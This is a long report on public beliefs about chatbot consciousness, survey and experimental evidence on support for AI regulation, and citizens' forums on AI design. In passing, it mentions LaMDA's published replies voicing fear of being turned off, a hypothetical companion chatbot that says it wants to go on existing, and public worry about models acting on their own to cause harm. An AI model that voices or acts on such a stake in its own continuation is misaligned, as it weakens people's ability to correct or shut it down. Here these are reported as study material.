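Users of different products also get different answers. When Comșa asked other chatbots in spring 2026 whether they were conscious, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 said no, as Gemini had. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude said they didn't know. GPT-5.2's flat denial seems inconsistent with OpenAI's rules, under which a model should avoid confident claims either way.

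The answer can change within one product too. When the researchers told the Qwen model to focus on its own processing before they questioned it, the average probability of a yes rose from 5% to 31%, mostly because it now agreed with a few statements, such as that it could attend to its own mental states. A user who spends an evening asking a chatbot about its inner life may unintentionally do something similar. The models also answered yes when told to always do so, so a company that builds a companion app on an open-weight model could remove the denial by adding one sentence to the instructions.

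A chatbot can sound like a person even when it firmly denies being conscious. Grok's answer listed the feelings it lacked, including "faint existential dread at 3 a.m. server time". Comșa notes how odd it is for a chatbot to say "I" while explaining that there is no self. A thoughtful denial also contains the kind of self-reflection that was associated with higher ratings of consciousness in the Korean study. The impression of a person may work like an optical illusion, which people still see after they know it is false.

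Comșa cites a 2026 study by Sharma and Bajaj in which telling users that a chatbot isn't conscious made it seem more human. Other backfire effects have mostly failed to replicate, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Comșa would prefer chatbots to admit uncertainty about whether they're conscious, perhaps without using "I" at all, but researchers don't yet know how users would respond.

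### Public disagreement among engineers and companies

People who look to experts hear conflicting answers. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine called the company's LaMDA model sentient and published conversations in which its replies described feelings and a fear of being turned off. Google replied that its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed the claim and that the evidence did not support it. The company dismissed Lemoine the following month.

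LaMDA's replies were full of emotion and self-reflection, the two features that stood out in the Korean study. Lemoine knew far more than most people about how such systems work and was still convinced that LaMDA was conscious. His case shows that technical knowledge doesn't always protect against that impression, though one case proves little about engineers. People who wanted to believe in conscious chatbots could also now cite someone who had worked on one.

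Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, took a very different position in an August 2025 essay. He saw no evidence that current AI is conscious, but warned that developers could soon build AI that seems conscious, and that people who believed the illusion would campaign for its rights. He urged companies not to build such systems. Peters lists the essay among the evidence that experts see little or no sign of consciousness in today's chatbots.

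Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025, on the grounds that its models might have experiences that matter morally. It later let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users.

These two positions are closer than they appear. A company can think its models are probably not conscious and still take modest precautions in case they are, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. In practice, the disagreement is about what to tell users. Suleyman wants chatbots that don't give the impression of consciousness, while Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, objects that a blunt denial implies more certainty than the science supports.

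Most people won't follow the argument that closely. Someone who reads only that an AI company is looking after its models' welfare may reasonably infer that the company thinks the models have feelings. Someone else may dismiss it as marketing, especially since many people distrust AI companies. Nobody seems to have tested either reaction in an experiment. Judging by the Sentience Institute's flat trend, none of these voices has had a large, lasting net effect on how many Americans think some AI is sentient. They may still have made corrections easier to resist, because a believer who hears that "experts say chatbots aren't conscious" can now name people in the industry who are less sure.

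### Sceptics who stop using a chatbot

A bad experience could protect the opposite misconception in a similar way. A lawyer who caught a chatbot inventing a court case in 2024 and never used one again would not see first-hand that later models had improved. The story would also be easier to remember and retell than a gradual fall in error rates.

In the May 2026 survey by Rainie and Anderson, 51% of Americans who used language models said they had completely abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly or gave inaccurate answers. But the survey doesn't show that they kept a low opinion of language models in general. About four in ten adults used two or more chatbots, so many who gave up on one may have switched to another.

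The share of users who thought language models were smarter than themselves also rose, from 49% in early 2025 to 56% in May 2026, so users as a group don't seem to have been stuck with old impressions. But the lawyer who quit in 2024 would not have been among them. To find out whether one failure can outweigh years of improvement, researchers would have to find people who quit after a bad experience, ask what they think a current model can do, and compare their answers with those of people who had an equally bad experience but kept using the models.

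## Polls and survey experiments on AI policy

In November 2026, 69% of US adults supported a ban on creating sentient AI, according to the Sentience Institute, though only about 17% thought that any existing AI was sentient. At least 52% of adults therefore supported the ban without believing that any existing AI was sentient. Persuading everyone in the 17% that no existing AI is sentient would leave most of the support for the ban in place.

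There is nothing inconsistent about this. A person can oppose human cloning without thinking that anyone has cloned a human.

Some policy views in the institute's surveys also changed while belief hardly changed. Between 2021 and 2026, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. Janet Pauketat, who led the surveys, links the decline to growing worry about harm from AI. The surveys can't confirm that explanation, but a belief that hardly changed is unlikely to have caused the decline.

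### What support for a ban means

Dreksler and colleagues asked a similar question in May 2024 and got a very different answer. Only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Among people who took a side, 43% supported a ban.

Part of the difference may come from the alternatives offered. Dreksler and colleagues also asked about milder measures, and 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately. People who can ask for regulation may feel less need to ask for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises a September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found nearly three-quarters of US adults in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and just under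 two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. More than a third must have supported both, which suggests that many people don't see them as competing options.

Support for banning sentient AI may also reflect a general wish to hold back advanced AI more than a considered view about sentience. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 1,099 US adults rated three bans from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average ratings were 4.82 for a global ban on developing sentience in AI, 4.66 for a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI. People who supported one ban tended to support the others.

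AI researchers were less keen on restrictions than the public. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41% of researchers agreed with immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, 40% disagreed, and 66% opposed a ban. The two groups made similar forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience, so disagreement about timing can't explain the 25-point gap over regulation. They differed more about danger, as 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Researchers also have more to lose from a ban, because it would stop some of their work.

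Both groups were more willing to ask developers to act, with 85% of the public and 68% of researchers agreeing that companies should start putting safeguards in place now. The question didn't specify what the safeguards were for.

### Users, parties and people who know more

If false beliefs about language models drove demand for regulation, people who use the models and people who avoid them might differ in how much regulation they want. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

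| Group | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not used AI in the past month | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light users | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| Democrats | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Republicans | 58% | 31% | 9% |

The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users could be chance, since the margin of error for that comparison is about nine points. Their expectations differed much more, with 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users thinking AI would have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Many people who like using AI evidently still want the government to do more about it.

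People who use AI often don't necessarily know more about it, however. In July 2026, researchers led from Rutgers University asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the average score was 48%, about what random guessing would produce, and daily users scored 49%. Daily users were much more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. The Annenberg comparison of users with non-users therefore shows that experience with AI makes little difference to demand for regulation, but not whether knowledge of AI affects it.

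Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide more direct evidence. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, even among people of similar age, education, income and perception of risk. This gives no support to the idea that demand for regulation comes from ignorance, though it is only a correlation, and people who worry about AI may read more about it.

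The same survey included an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals. The researchers randomly and independently varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let them estimate how much each feature influenced the choice. Participants chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%. Their preferences for government and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

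Participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare before choosing, so their preference for safety was not simply a reaction to hearing only bad news. This preference was weaker among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, so the people most likely to advise a government may underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

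Opinions differ more by party than by AI use, but the size of the party gap depends on the question. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks. Some Democrats in the Annenberg survey may have been expressing their opinion of Donald Trump, since they were judging what the government had done while he was president.

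The partisan gap in confidence about AI can reverse without a matching change in policy views. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers team they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Republicans are now only slightly less keen on strict rules than Democrats, though they should be much less keen if confidence determined policy preferences.

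The parties' supporters also share several priorities. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. AI was developing too quickly according to 64% of all adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said they trusted neither.

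The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which covers an earlier round of the survey, describes another sign that neither party has yet made AI its own issue. Respondents judged whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. About a quarter of respondents thought there would have been no difference.

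### Perceived risk and trust

People's expectations of harm predict their views on AI policy much better than their education does. Bullock and colleagues combined answers about the three bans into one score and answers about slowing AI down into another. Among people with similar demographic characteristics, exposure to AI and levels of trust, those who perceived one standard deviation more risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans. Education had no effect on either score. People with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing it, but no more or less supportive of bans.

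Demographics and exposure explained 6% to 8% of the variation in these policy views. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

These figures are large for a survey of this kind, partly because the questions are similar. People who agree that AI "may be harmful to future generations" have already partly agreed that someone should restrain it. The survey also can't show which view came first. People who want to slow AI down because they dislike the companies may then be more willing to agree that it is dangerous.

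Bullock and colleagues report that, after adjusting for other kinds of trust, people who trusted government more were more supportive of slowing AI. Without that adjustment, the study's main measure of government trust was almost unrelated to support (a correlation of −0.05), and people who gave higher ratings on a simple question about trusting governments were less supportive (−0.28). People who trust governments tend to trust AI companies as well, and people who trust the companies see less need to slow them down.

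People can distrust the government and still want it to act on AI. In the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of US adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. The survey also found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Explaining how a chatbot picks its next word wouldn't reassure people whose doubts are about politicians and executives.

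Other polls also find that people's views on AI policy vary with the effects they expect AI to have. In the February and March round of the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This 40-point gap is much bigger than the gap between parties. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs are more likely to want to restrict it.

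In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) modelled how answers to a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany depended on one another. Whether people had heard of the EU's planned AI rules depended mainly on how interested they were and whether they had looked for information. Whether they wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on their politics and on whether they thought the EU rules were too strict, too lenient or about right. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such effect of ideology across their seven countries, perhaps because they used people's position on a left–right scale while the German model used voting intention. In neither study was knowing more associated with wanting AI left unregulated.

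### Experiments that give people information

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans to test whether new information would change their policy views. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy, for example by making heating and cooling more efficient. Others read about the electricity AI consumes and the resulting emissions. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing.

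The texts had a strong effect on beliefs. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less. It started at 41.7 on a scale of the same length. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. The two texts left beliefs 50 points apart but support for regulation only about 10 points apart. That 10-point gap is uncertain, because the positive text's effect was not statistically significant and the negative text's effect was significant only on a one-sided test planned in advance.

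These results fit the familiar pattern in which beliefs change and opinions mostly don't. But the positive text also raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, three-quarters of its effect on beliefs. The text had described how this kind of technology saves energy, which is a direct reason to subsidise it. People have many reasons besides electricity for wanting to regulate AI companies, so the opinion that changed most was the one that depended on the fact in question, as with fact-checks.

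These results may not apply directly to corrections, because both texts were one-sided selections of real effects and neither corrected a false belief. The researchers also measured everything in a single session. Every group that read a text rated itself as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about four or five points out of 100. Perhaps a text that raises an unfamiliar issue makes people notice how little they know about it, whereas Chen and colleagues' explanatory videos made viewers more confident.

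The effect of information about jobs seems to depend on what people already know. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. If better-informed people respond more strongly to such warnings, teaching the public about technology could make the warnings more effective.

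Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a larger test of information about jobs, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June, with a planned 1,500 participants. One group watches a video on how technology can replace workers, another on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group on an unrelated idea in economics. The researchers then measure expectations about jobs and incomes, and support for regulating AI and redistributing income. For half the participants, the questions begin with a reminder to think about advances in AI. The registry entry dates from before data collection finished and contains no results.

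The trial should show whether a lesson in economics can change what people want from government. But both videos describe real effects of technology, and economists disagree about which will dominate with AI. If support for regulation rises after one video and falls after the other, the result will show that policy views respond to emphasis, but not which group is better informed. A separate experiment is still needed to test whether correcting the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database changes policy views.

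### Choices that might depend on a false belief

An effect on specific policy choices might not show up in answers to general questions about regulation, but many specific measures are unrelated to what a language model is. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 82% of Americans would ban political campaigns from using deepfakes in their advertisements, with support from 85% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats. In the Rutgers survey, about three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them. Someone can support either measure whether they think chatbots are databases, word predictors or conscious beings.

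A false belief is more likely to affect judgments about liability. Strong majorities of the public and the researchers told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI system with subjective experience should answer for its own actions. A juror who thinks a chatbot is conscious might blame it for bad medical advice and hold its developer less responsible. This is a guess, since the respondents may have wanted to hold the developer responsible too, but it would be worth testing because a chatbot has no money to pay damages.

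False beliefs about companion chatbots could affect policy views in different ways. Someone who thinks a companion has feelings might oppose a rule that forces the company to switch it off, while someone who thinks it is a trivial machine might see no need to protect a lonely teenager from it. But people can support protections for children without having a view about consciousness, and 61% of adults in the summer Annenberg survey expected AI to have a negative impact on children's safety online. In Pew's survey, only 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of all adults, used one for companionship, so most voters would be judging these products without having used a chatbot that way.

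Much of the law on AI personhood did not originate in concerns about consciousness, even though legal personhood seems to depend most directly on it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law has a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Given these lists, legislators were evidently responding to more than claims that chatbots have feelings. Campaigners elsewhere had won legal rights for rivers, and some had proposed the same for Utah's Great Salt Lake.

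A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop them from becoming legal persons, marrying or owning property. It would also make people and companies responsible for harm their systems cause. Its sponsor, the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, told a local television station that he wanted to prevent AI systems from ever having human agency in law as they get better at acting like people. His argument is about behaviour and legal power, and it would apply whether or not the systems felt anything.

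The bill's practical clauses don't need the declaration. The law already grants personhood without regard to consciousness, since corporations are legal persons although nobody thinks they are conscious, and dogs aren't, although almost everybody thinks dogs are conscious. A legislature that wants developers to pay for the harm their products do can make them liable. The bill declares as fact something science can't yet settle, which makes a reasonable rule look as if it depends on an uncertain claim.

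Most Americans wouldn't give AI the rights of a citizen even if they thought it was conscious. Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. Both groups were least supportive of autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and "computing rights" such as access to energy and updates. Still, 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers supported computing rights, so belief in conscious AI could have some practical consequences.

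The public's median answer was that they would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Their median estimate for current systems was 5%. Lowering that estimate would not change how a typical person thinks we should treat a chatbot, though it could matter for the small minority whose estimate is already above their own threshold.

Support for limits on development can change quickly for reasons unrelated to any of these beliefs. Between the two Annenberg surveys in 2026, opposition to building data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and their opposition rose by about the same amount, so people did change their minds within four months. Heavy users were almost as opposed as non-users (60% and 64%). The surveys don't show why opposition rose, but people can object to a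 data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills without having any opinion on what its computers are used for.

### Bad rules and dismissed concerns

Legislators still need to understand how language models work. A legislator who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers, and who wants to help people it has defamed, might write a law requiring the company to find the false entry and delete it. But a model's false statement usually comes from the combined effect of a huge number of weights, so there may be no entry to delete. The company could filter the output or retrain the model, and the law would have to be written with those remedies in mind. A few misinformed members of the relevant committee could do more damage than millions of misinformed voters, whom pollsters rarely ask about such details.

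Mistakes about whether AI systems are conscious could also do harm in either direction, and a government can't learn from an opinion poll which mistake it is making. Dreksler and colleagues warn that attributing experience to systems that lack it could misdirect resources and responsibility, and that denying it to systems that have it could leave them without protection.

The opposite danger is that companies and officials will treat public concern as a misunderstanding they can explain away. The polls offer little support for that view. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Most people's reasons for concern involve jobs, privacy, safety and who is in control, and an executive who explains next-word prediction in response to a question about layoffs hasn't answered it.

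According to CBS News, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That worry is about what the models will do, and a model wouldn't need feelings to do harm. Many researchers share the worry even though they know that current chatbots are probably not conscious. Someone who tells the public that chatbots don't really want anything may be right about the chatbots' experiences, but that is no reason to think chatbots are safe.

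## Citizens' forums where people learn about AI and then decide

A deliberative forum gives ordinary citizens time to study a question before they give an opinion. The organisers usually contact a large random sample and choose from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. Participants get a briefing that sets out arguments on each side. They discuss it in small groups, agree on questions, put these to experts with differing views, and then hold another discussion. In the most careful designs, participants answer the same survey before and after the forum, as does a control group that doesn't take part.

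Whoever writes a correction chooses which false belief to address and supplies the true one. In a forum, participants choose what to ask the experts, hear more than one answer, and have to give reasons to people who may not share their views. They can also raise objections, as people could in the AI conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs. But organisers mostly measure opinions about rules, which have no correct answer, so a participant's change of opinion, or lack of one, doesn't show whether they learned how a chatbot works.

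### How humanlike should a chatbot be?

On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how chatbots should behave. Meta sponsored the event and ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results.

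The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,000 members of its online panels, and 5,476 said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave the pros and cons of 38 proposals. Participants talked by video on a platform that automatically managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had stayed quiet and intervened if anyone was abusive.

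Three of the questions asked how humanlike chatbots should be.

| Country | Chatbots should be humanlike | Opposed to humanlike chatbots if users don't know | In favour of humanlike chatbots if users know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48% → 48% | 54% → 64% | 53% → 63% |
| Germany | 42% → 40% | 71% → 79% | 53% → 58% |
| Spain | 38% → 54% | 67% → 71% | 46% → 62% |
| United States | 39% → 43% | 61% → 71% | 47% → 52% |

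The Spanish participants became keener on humanlike chatbots, while the Germans, who discussed the same proposals, became slightly less keen. Views within a country could also diverge. Brazilian men were 7 points more favourable than Brazilian women before the weekend and 14 points more favourable after it. As in the nanotechnology experiment, people given the same information didn't all come to the same view.

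The control group makes some of these changes look less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 10, German participants' support for humanlike chatbots whose users don't know fell by 0.69 points. In the control group, which had no briefing and no discussion, it fell by 0.50. The forum's own effect is the difference between the two changes:

−0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19

A difference that small could easily be chance. Opinion on this proposal clearly changed more among participants than in the control group only in Brazil, and opinion on humanlike chatbots whose users do know did so only in Spain. Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons (36 proposals in four countries), and 30 were statistically significant. If the forum had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance, so it probably did change some opinions, but far fewer than the before-and-after figures suggest. The largest effect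 was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.15 points more among participants than in the control group.

The comparison is weaker than in a good experiment because only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds than people who only fill in a survey.

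### What participants learned in a weekend

The 2023 forum tested participants' knowledge with five questions, one of which asked them to choose an accurate definition of how chatbots work. The share who chose it rose from 30% to 37% in the United States, from 44% to 49% in Germany and from 41% to 47% in Spain. In Brazil it fell slightly, from 38% to 37%. More than half of the participants in every country still didn't choose the right definition after spending two days on the subject and reading a briefing that contained the answer.

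The share of participants who knew what "hallucination" means rose from 34% to 50% among Americans and from 40% to 60% among Germans. Yet the share who agreed that chatbots may misinterpret questions or give incorrect answers was 74% both before and after among Americans, and rose by only about four points among Germans. Many people evidently knew that chatbots make mistakes before they knew the word for it, so learning the word added little to their awareness.

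On the questions with a single right answer, knowledge tended to rise where "don't know" answers fell. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than giving up false beliefs. If so, these gains are weak evidence about correcting misconceptions, since it is easier to teach someone who has no belief about a subject than someone who is sure of a wrong one. The researchers report test results only for participants, so it isn't clear how much the control group would have improved just by seeing the questions twice. Some of the learning may also have come from using chatbots, because the share of Americans who had used one rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys.

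Nobody asked the participants whether they thought chatbots were conscious. This omission is unfortunate in a forum on humanlike design, because someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings might see a humanlike manner as honest, while someone who thinks it is a database might see that manner as a trick.

### Forums on agents and on a state law

Meta and the Stanford lab then held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in October 2024, with a control group of 1,033. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember past conversations, provided users know about this and can control it, and preferred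 agents adapted to their region over standardised ones.

In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives figures for how much the discussion changed participants' views. The lab planned another industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

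A month before the 2025 industry forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held one about Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law covers systems that make predictions about people, for example in hiring or housing, and not chatbots, so the forum has little bearing on beliefs about language models. It does show that organisers can apply the method, including control groups, to a specific law.

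### Public panels in Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium ran a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations, got 1,170 volunteers and chose 60 people, who met for three weekends. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains that the organisers let the citizens' own concerns set the agenda, because an opening lecture on AI and its challenges would have framed the debate for them. The panel began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and experts then answered the questions that came up.

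The organisers kept explanations of how AI works out of the discussions because they thought that technical details might soon be obsolete and that the citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological". They also didn't test the citizens' knowledge. But in their final text, the citizens wrote that "we need to understand how AI works" and asked for public information campaigns on the subject.

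On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The panel had no control group, but it is hard to think of anything else in those two months that would have changed Belgians' opinions so much. Some of the change may have come from participants wanting to please the hosts.

Although the panel's members had come to trust AI more, their first message to governments was that AI must help workers without replacing them. They listed lost pay and rising unemployment among the risks and wanted governments to prepare for AI's effects on jobs.

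Something similar happened in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, when 40 people met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Unlike the Belgians, they started with a lecture that covered how AI works. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that participants viewed AI significantly more favourably at the end. They nevertheless proposed a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit it, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

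The Swiss participants also urged people to "avoid humanizing AI", although it can imitate some human characteristics. This is the closest any of these forums came to a statement about machine minds. But it is advice on how to treat AI, and a person could follow it while unsure whether AI is conscious.

| Forum | Test of knowledge | Control group | Questions about consciousness | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
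| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | Five questions | 1,108 people | None reported | Just after the event |
| Belgium, 2024 | None | None reported | None reported | End of the panel |
| Switzerland, 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Final day |

Participants in all three forums ended up more positive about AI, as the deficit model would predict. The last surveys came too soon to show whether the change lasted. Fact-checks lose about half of their effect within two weeks. Opinions that people have defended in front of others might last longer, but these forums didn't test that.

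### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on what a chatbot is

Suppose three people in a forum have different ideas about chatbots. Ana thinks a chatbot looks up its answers, Ben thinks it is conscious, and Carla knows it predicts words. All three could support a rule that chatbots must tell users that they're talking to a machine. Ana doesn't want people to expect sympathy from a database, Ben thinks pretending to be human is a lie whoever does it, and Carla knows how easily fluent text misleads people. They can agree on the rule without agreeing on what a chatbot is, because the rule is about what users are entitled to know.

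Most of the proposals in the 2023 forum dealt with consent, privacy, offensive jokes and romance. Large majorities in all four countries wanted users to be able to see and delete their chat history. People who had used chatbots and people who hadn't held broadly similar views, and the gaps between them generally narrowed. "Don't know" answers to the question about humanlike design also fell in every country. These results came even though most participants couldn't pick out the right definition of how a chatbot works.

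Other rules do depend on the facts. The forum asked which sources chatbots should draw their information from, and after the discussion between 65% and 84% of participants in each country approved of globally recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization. The owner of a database could follow that rule by deleting entries from all other sources. A language model has no entries to delete, so a company would have to make the chatbot search approved pages, and the model might still add claims that aren't on them. Ana would vote for the rule without seeing this difficulty, and a question about where chatbots draw their information from wouldn't alert her to it.

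Ben and Carla would probably disagree about whether a company may delete a companion chatbot that says it wants to go on existing. None of the forums asked participants a question like that, so the participants' agreement doesn't show that people can settle rules of this kind while disagreeing about consciousness.

To find out how much errors about mechanism matter, researchers could compare the votes of participants who chose the right definition with everyone else's. Chang and colleagues broke down the results by sex, age, education and chatbot use, but not by knowledge. If the two groups voted alike on consent but differently on sources, organisers would know to give a technical briefing on sources but not on consent.

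Participants can also be held back by not knowing enough about subjects other than AI. In the Belgian panel, two people had doubts about the message on the economic system because they thought citizens knew too little about it. A third agreed with another message but abstained because he felt unable to take a full part in the debate. Americans don't think values alone should decide AI policy. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults surveyed in October 2025 wanted about 57% of the policy debate to focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

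Agreement is also easy to reach when a statement is vague. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents spoke for invented people and drafted rules for groups of AI systems. The agents agreed at the earliest point the software allowed. They showed real disagreement only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget between four priorities. Real people probably agree less readily than simulated ones, but the near-unanimous votes in Belgium were on broad messages, and the panel might have split if forced to choose between retraining workers and funding research.

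### Objections and the organisers' replies

Meta sells AI products, so it has an interest in what these forums conclude. It chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The proposals were about how chatbots should treat their users, so participants who wanted fewer chatbots had no proposal to vote for. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded from the results that people accept the technology more as they talk about it, and suggested that advertisers could benefit from teaching consumers about it. Meta hopes to sell personalized AI, and in its summary of the 2024 forum it says that the results broadly support "a vision for personalized AI".

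Meta answers that working with outside partners guards against bias. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says the company publishes the results for other companies, researchers and governments to use. For the 2025 forum, academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance. These are good safeguards against a slanted briefing, but they do less about the choice of subject, since a balanced account of how agents should ask for consent still leaves out whether companies should be releasing agents yet. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* justifies taking part anyway on the practical grounds that companies are already releasing agents and settling these questions by default.

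Public institutions have interests too. The Swiss participants asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, their host, as an example of where it should go. They also named Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped build. An EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, which covered Swiss AI projects. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the survey before the assembly had already found that people trusted universities more than any other institution to develop AI responsibly. The proposal may well be sensible, but participants' ratings can't rule out that EPFL influenced them, because people seldom notice what a briefing leaves out.

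The forums are also small, and most people turn down the invitation. Among the 734 people who answered the Swiss survey, those willing to attend were more likely to have a university-level education (49%, compared with 44%) and less likely to be on the political right (7%, compared with 11%). To correct for this, the Swiss adjusted the odds in their draw, and the Belgians paid each member €320, arranged childcare and sent half their invitations to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances. Members with more status may still dominate the discussion, an old criticism that Anthis and colleagues cite. Stanford's automatic queue and prompts are meant to prevent this.

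None of these measures helps people who didn't attend. Sixty Belgians learned about AI, and the rest of the country would have had to hear about it from them or from the news. The panel complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest.

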